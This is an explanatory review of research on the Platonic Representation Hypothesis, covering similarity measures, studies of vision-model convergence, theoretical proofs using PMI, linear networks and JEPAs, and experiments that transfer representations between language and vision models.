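The height of the plateau depends on the measure. On CKA, image and text models reached 83% to 92% of the agreement found between two vision models. On representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items from closest to farthest and compares the rankings, they reached only 51% to 58%. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the vectors vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions in each network, the rankings from an image model and a text model correlated at 0.75. With all directions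 included, the correlation fell to 0.55. Two vision models, or two language models, agree on the remaining directions, so those directions aren't noise.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it. Their results for photographs of the same category fit this conclusion less well, because there image and text models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher share than across the full ranking. The plateau may also be an artifact of the captions, which all came from a single model that may leave out the same visual details however long its captions are.

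Pictures with several valid captions cause a different problem. As Koepke and colleagues added more generated pictures for each caption, the neighbour score for lists of ten fell from 0.119 to 0.012 because the lists filled up with pictures of the same thing. CKA and RSA barely changed. The researchers treat this drop as a fault of the neighbour score, which works properly only when observation is one-to-one, and don't count it against the hypothesis.

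### What 162 vision models have in common

The dispute over captions doesn't affect the simpler claim that vision models are becoming more alike. In May 2026, Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined that claim in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects and broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 "dimensions". Each dimension scores every photograph on how strongly it shows some property, such as being food or having a certain colour. They then measured how well each dimension reappeared in the other 161 models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

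Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agree only to about 0.84, so 0.54 is roughly two thirds of the achievable score.

How widely a model's dimensions were shared was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). Training on the larger version of ImageNet made no difference either. In the first test of 2024, the strong models were the ones that resembled each other, but Huh and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, while Mahner and colleagues compared every model with all the rest, including weak ones. A group of strong models could be close to each other without being close to the average, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Even so, a correlation of 0.08 across 162 models is hard to explain if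 scale drives convergence as directly as the hypothesis says.

The content of the shared dimensions supports Huh and colleagues more. Human raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. They saw no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but found that 80% of the most shared ones grouped objects by meaning, either alone or together with appearance. Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted the activity of cells in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out.

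Mahner and colleagues suggest that these dimensions reflect the visual world itself. They also note that their models come from a field that builds systems for tasks humans find useful, and that their photographs show objects humans care about. Either of these facts could produce agreement on human categories.

### Shared relations, different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues observed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes both the scale of the measure and its use of distances, so it can't show which change made the convergence disappear.

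To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*. This is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, with the shuffling correction, this score rose with capability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

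They then made both scores depend on distance. After adjusting for overall scale, each shared link counted for less the more its length differed between the two networks. Under a mild penalty, the local score kept 86% of its value and the global score 83%. Under a penalty that cuts a link's weight by more than half for a 10% difference in length, the scores kept 39% and 35%. When even a 1% difference had about that effect, both kept less than 6%. The penalty necessarily lowers the scores somewhat, as You and colleagues point out. It is more telling that both scores also rose less steeply with capability as the penalty grew. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

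On this account, stronger networks increasingly agree about which things belong together, but agree much less about how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues found support for this using RSA, which covers all pairs of items but uses only the ranking of their distances. For the 19 older language models, RSA scores still rose clearly with capability after the shuffling correction. So Gröger and colleagues probably chose the wrong distinction when they separated local from global.

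The spanning tree is less global than it sounds. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of its close match with the neighbour score is to be expected. You et al. also used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as everyone before them, and nobody has yet tested whether the agreement between the trees holds in a pool of millions.

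## What the networks converge on: the 2024 argument and the later proofs

The retests measure how far networks agree, but they don't explain why. Huh and colleagues argued informally for why networks would converge and proposed a mathematical description of what they converge on. Other researchers have since proved related results under stricter assumptions.

### Three pressures and their assumptions

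Training searches a set of possible networks for one with low error on the data, often with a penalty for complexity. Huh and colleagues argue that each part of this search pushes networks toward similar representations.

Each added task leaves fewer representations that work for all the tasks, and next-word prediction already counts as many tasks. The argument assumes that the remaining representations resemble each other, although even a small set can contain very different ones. It also assumes that the tasks depend on the same features of the world.

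Larger networks come closer to the best representation because they can express more solutions. This argument assumes that a single optimum exists, that there is enough data to find it, and that different objectives have nearly the same optimum. The last assumption is strong, because predicting a word and filling in a patch of a photograph are quite different tasks.

The rest of the convergence has to come from a bias toward simple fits. Huh and colleagues attribute this bias partly to penalties that designers add, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but argue that networks have it even without such penalties. For networks to converge, though, the simplest fit must be much the same for all of them.

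Tasks and model size mainly constrain a network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs can still have different kernels if one of them stretches its representation in one layer and undoes the stretching in a later one. Only a bias toward simplicity could favor one of these networks over the other, and Huh and colleagues don't work out how it would.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and his colleagues are more exact about what the networks converge on, though they call their answer "just one concrete candidate". They imagine a world that is a sequence of separate events, with one-to-one observations of each event. The network is trained by *contrastive learning* to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two observations' vectors, the same multiply-and-add step that defines the kernel.

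Suppose the events are colours, and red, orange and blue each have probability 0.1. By chance, red and orange would make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all pairs. If they make up 0.03 of the nearby pairs, they occur together three times as often as chance. If red and blue make up 0.002, they occur together a fifth as often. The logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(red, orange) = log(0.03 / 0.01) = log 3 = 1.10

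PMI(red, blue) = log(0.002 / 0.01) = log 0.2 = −1.61

If half the training pairs are nearby pairs and half are random, the odds that red with orange is a nearby pair are 3 to 1. The ideal score is the logarithm of those odds, 1.10. For red with blue the odds are 1 to 5, which gives −1.61. A different mix of training pairs shifts every score by the same constant c, so a perfectly trained network satisfies

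⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

An image network receives pixels, and a text network receives words. Because observation is one-to-one, the pixels for red occur exactly as often as the word "red", and they occur near the pixels for orange as often as "red" occurs near "orange". The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the two values stay at 1.10 and −1.61, and both networks learn the same kernel, apart from the constant.

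Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, so Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth" enough. Their condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Red and orange violate it, and forks and plates would too. Suitable vectors may still exist in such cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the proof doesn't guarantee them for the regularities a network is supposed to learn.

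Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart from CIFAR-10 images, computed the PMI of each pair of colours, and placed the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI lay close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and made similar layouts from the distances between the vectors from two text models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in missing words. After rotation and rescaling, all three layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people.

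This illustrates the argument directly, but it is an easy case because colours have only three dimensions and neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface. The researchers also present the match as a picture rather than a score.

The derivation also doesn't cover most of the situations the hypothesis is about. If a caption uses "warm" for both red and orange, the text has one event where the image has two, and the kernels can't match. Nor does the proof cover the language models in the Wikipedia test, which had learned to predict the next word rather than to sort pairs, though Huh and colleagues cite evidence that such models learn co-occurrence too.

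### A proof for linear networks

In July 2025, Ziyin and Chuang took up the problem of stretching in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They studied *embedded deep linear networks*, in which every trained layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after these layers represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width and depth. They receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs and learn to predict the same noisy targets.

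Most of the best solutions are not platonic. If a toy network has two layers with one weight each, and the product of the weights must be 6, then weights of 1 and 6 give the same outputs as 2 and 3. Similarly, with full matrices, one layer can stretch some directions more than others while the next layer compensates, so equally good networks can have very different kernels.

The training method, stochastic gradient descent, breaks the tie. It adjusts the weights in finite steps using a few examples at a time, which slightly favors solutions where individual examples pull weakly on the weights. In the toy network, the pull on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the total squared pull is proportional to 1² + 6² = 37 for the first pair and 2² + 3² = 13 for the second. It is lowest, at 12, when both weights are about 2.45.

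Ziyin and Chuang prove that in the full model this preference selects a solution that is unique up to rotation and scale and doesn't depend on the view of the data. As a result, every layer of one network has the same kernel, up to scale, as every layer of the other.

None of the three pressures proposed in 2024 causes the alignment in this model. The networks learn a single task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor the simplicity of that function can favor one solution over another. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as a source of simplicity, breaks the alignment. So do infinitely small training steps, stopping at a poorer solution, and data with features unique to one view. Transforming the targets also breaks it, which matters because a captioned photograph doesn't give an image network and a language model the same targets.

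Real networks also differ from the model in that their early and late layers are not alike. If they were alike, CKA could not have matched corresponding layers in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The theorem shows that training alone can produce perfect agreement, but it poorly describes the partial agreement that researchers have measured.

### Balestriero and LeCun's theorem

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proved a result for a method closer to current practice. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns from *positive pairs*, which are inputs the designer declares related, such as two crops of a photograph. Training draws the vectors of each pair together. A second term in the training objective keeps the vectors spread out, since otherwise the network could succeed by giving every input the same vector.

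The theorem is that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and no two states produce the same observation.
- Each network reaches the best possible solution, as if it had unlimited data.
- All modalities pair the same states equally often. If two moments on a street form a pair in the images, their descriptions must form a pair in the text.
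- The best solution is unique up to a rotation.

Like the PMI argument, the proof treats pixels and words as different names for the same states, so networks trained on the same pairs of states are solving the same problem.

Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a version in which the vectors have equal variance in every direction. In this version, the network learns the strongest patterns in a table of how often states form pairs, relative to how common the states are. With the colours above, the entries would be 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 for red and orange, and 0.02 for red and blue. A network with k dimensions has a unique solution, up to rotation, if the kth pattern is stronger than the next one. Uniqueness is still an assumption for the training method in their own experiments.

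If the modalities' pairs differ, a second theorem bounds the misalignment in terms of how much the two tables differ. The theory therefore identifies which pairs designers must choose to make the networks agree, but it doesn't predict that networks will converge as they grow.

Balestriero and LeCun also use this to explain why language models align only partly with vision. They call two photographs of one scene *good views* and two crops of one photograph, which also share lighting and camera angle, *bad views*. A network trained on bad views may use some of its dimensions to represent lighting or wording, which no rotation can match to the other modality.

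Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, has the form of a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a text and its next token. These are bad views because both come from the same document and share its author's style. Balestriero and LeCun prove the mathematical form but not the conclusion about alignment, which they call "a prediction to test rather than a corollary".

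A small test with human captions supports the prediction. It used Flickr photographs with five captions each to train the same text network in three ways, then compared each version with a separately trained image network. The neighbour score was 0.062 for training with pairs of different captions, 0.047 with two damaged copies of one caption and 0.042 with next-token prediction.

Their main result is larger. A good-view text model with 109 million parameters, trained on texts from 940 million web images, scored 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 600 times its size, scored 0.154. When the same small network was trained on the same texts by next-token prediction, it scored 0.111 after 900 million samples. The good-view model nearly matched that, at 0.109, after 21.6 million samples, or 42 times fewer. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so it used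 14 times fewer texts. Balestriero and LeCun did not score earlier checkpoints of the next-token model, which might have reached 0.111 sooner.

The score of 0.184 is an average of three runs. A fourth run, with a different weight on the spreading term, scored 0.121, and the researchers then chose the better weight for the others. The average of all four is 0.168, which is still above Qwen's score.

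The training texts are a bigger problem for the comparison. Two of the three texts for each image came from LLaVA, an image-captioning model that takes in pictures through CLIP. Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this matters with a smaller, 33-million-parameter model:

| Texts for each image | Number of images | Score with good views | Score with bad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and two generated captions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
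| Two generated captions only | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Web text, plus a text-only model's paraphrase for the good views | 2.24 million | 0.060 | 0.055 |

On the 2.24 million images, replacing the paraphrase with the captioner's texts raised the good-view score from 0.060 to 0.107. With the generated captions alone, the choice of views made almost no difference on this benchmark. The small model's lead over Qwen therefore depends on text that contains information from paired images and captions, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Their comparisons on identical texts still show that the training method matters, though the size of its effect depends on the texts.

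In one of their video experiments, DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of a clip (0.132). The theory predicts this, but it also means that two networks can agree because they were trained on the same kind of pairs, without either being closer to reality.

### Whether one network can use another's representations

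Two representations can have a high similarity score without being interchangeable. Translating between them is a stricter test, especially without examples of which items match. According to Balestriero and LeCun, Jha and colleagues translated without such examples in 2025, between models that turn texts into vectors.

In October 2026, Schnaus and colleagues, including Isola, extended the idea to images and text. Their method finds clusters in each set of vectors, matches the clusters by their arrangement and refines a rotation between the two sets. Balestriero and LeCun reran it with DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, using photographs from one half of a dataset and captions from the other half. They then assigned each new photograph to the category whose name lay closest after the rotation. With ten categories, this was correct 83.4% of the time. On a set with 100 categories, the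 right one was among the five closest 47.6% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Neither network was trained on matched images and captions, and the rotation wasn't fitted to them either, so this is stronger evidence of a geometry shared across modalities than a score on the Wikipedia benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a language model can use another model's internal state. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model normally outputs "Berlin". They replaced the first model's vector at "Germany" with a rotated and rescaled version of a second model's vector at "France". If the transfer works, the first model's later layers retrieve "Paris".

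Across 20 pairings of 12 language models, the median success rate was 41%. The median rate was 55% when the researchers inserted the model's own vector for "France", so the foreign vector worked about three quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. The researchers fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. Passing a vector through a third model first retained a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. More flexible maps rarely did better, which suggests that a rotation captures most of what these models share about such facts.

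Trask called the hypothesis validated based on this language-only study, and wrote that networks are converging on "the same neurons". But the researchers tested only facts that both models in a pair already knew. A rotation also mixes all the numbers in a vector, so two networks that match after a rotation may not share any individual neurons.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) tried a similar transfer from language to vision that November in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's internal space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from a language model to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, using 1,446 words that did not include the names of the test objects. Then they took the language model's direction for "elephant" minus its direction for "dog", rotated it,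 and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a dog photograph.

Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. Across four language models and a range of objects, the swap worked 87% of the time on full images, versus 99% with Qwen3-VL's own directions. When the researchers changed only one half of a picture, the answer changed only for that half in 92% of tests. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it could have learned the shared arrangement from language.

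Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. All 437 pairings with language models showed some transfer both ways, but the transferred directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own. When they steered the classifiers, about two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories, so a push towards one breed of dog could raise the scores of other breeds too. The classifiers had also learned from human category labels, which carry some of the structure of language. In DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learned without labels, the researchers found no more alignment of this kind than in networks with randomised layers, and the scores fell as the models grew.
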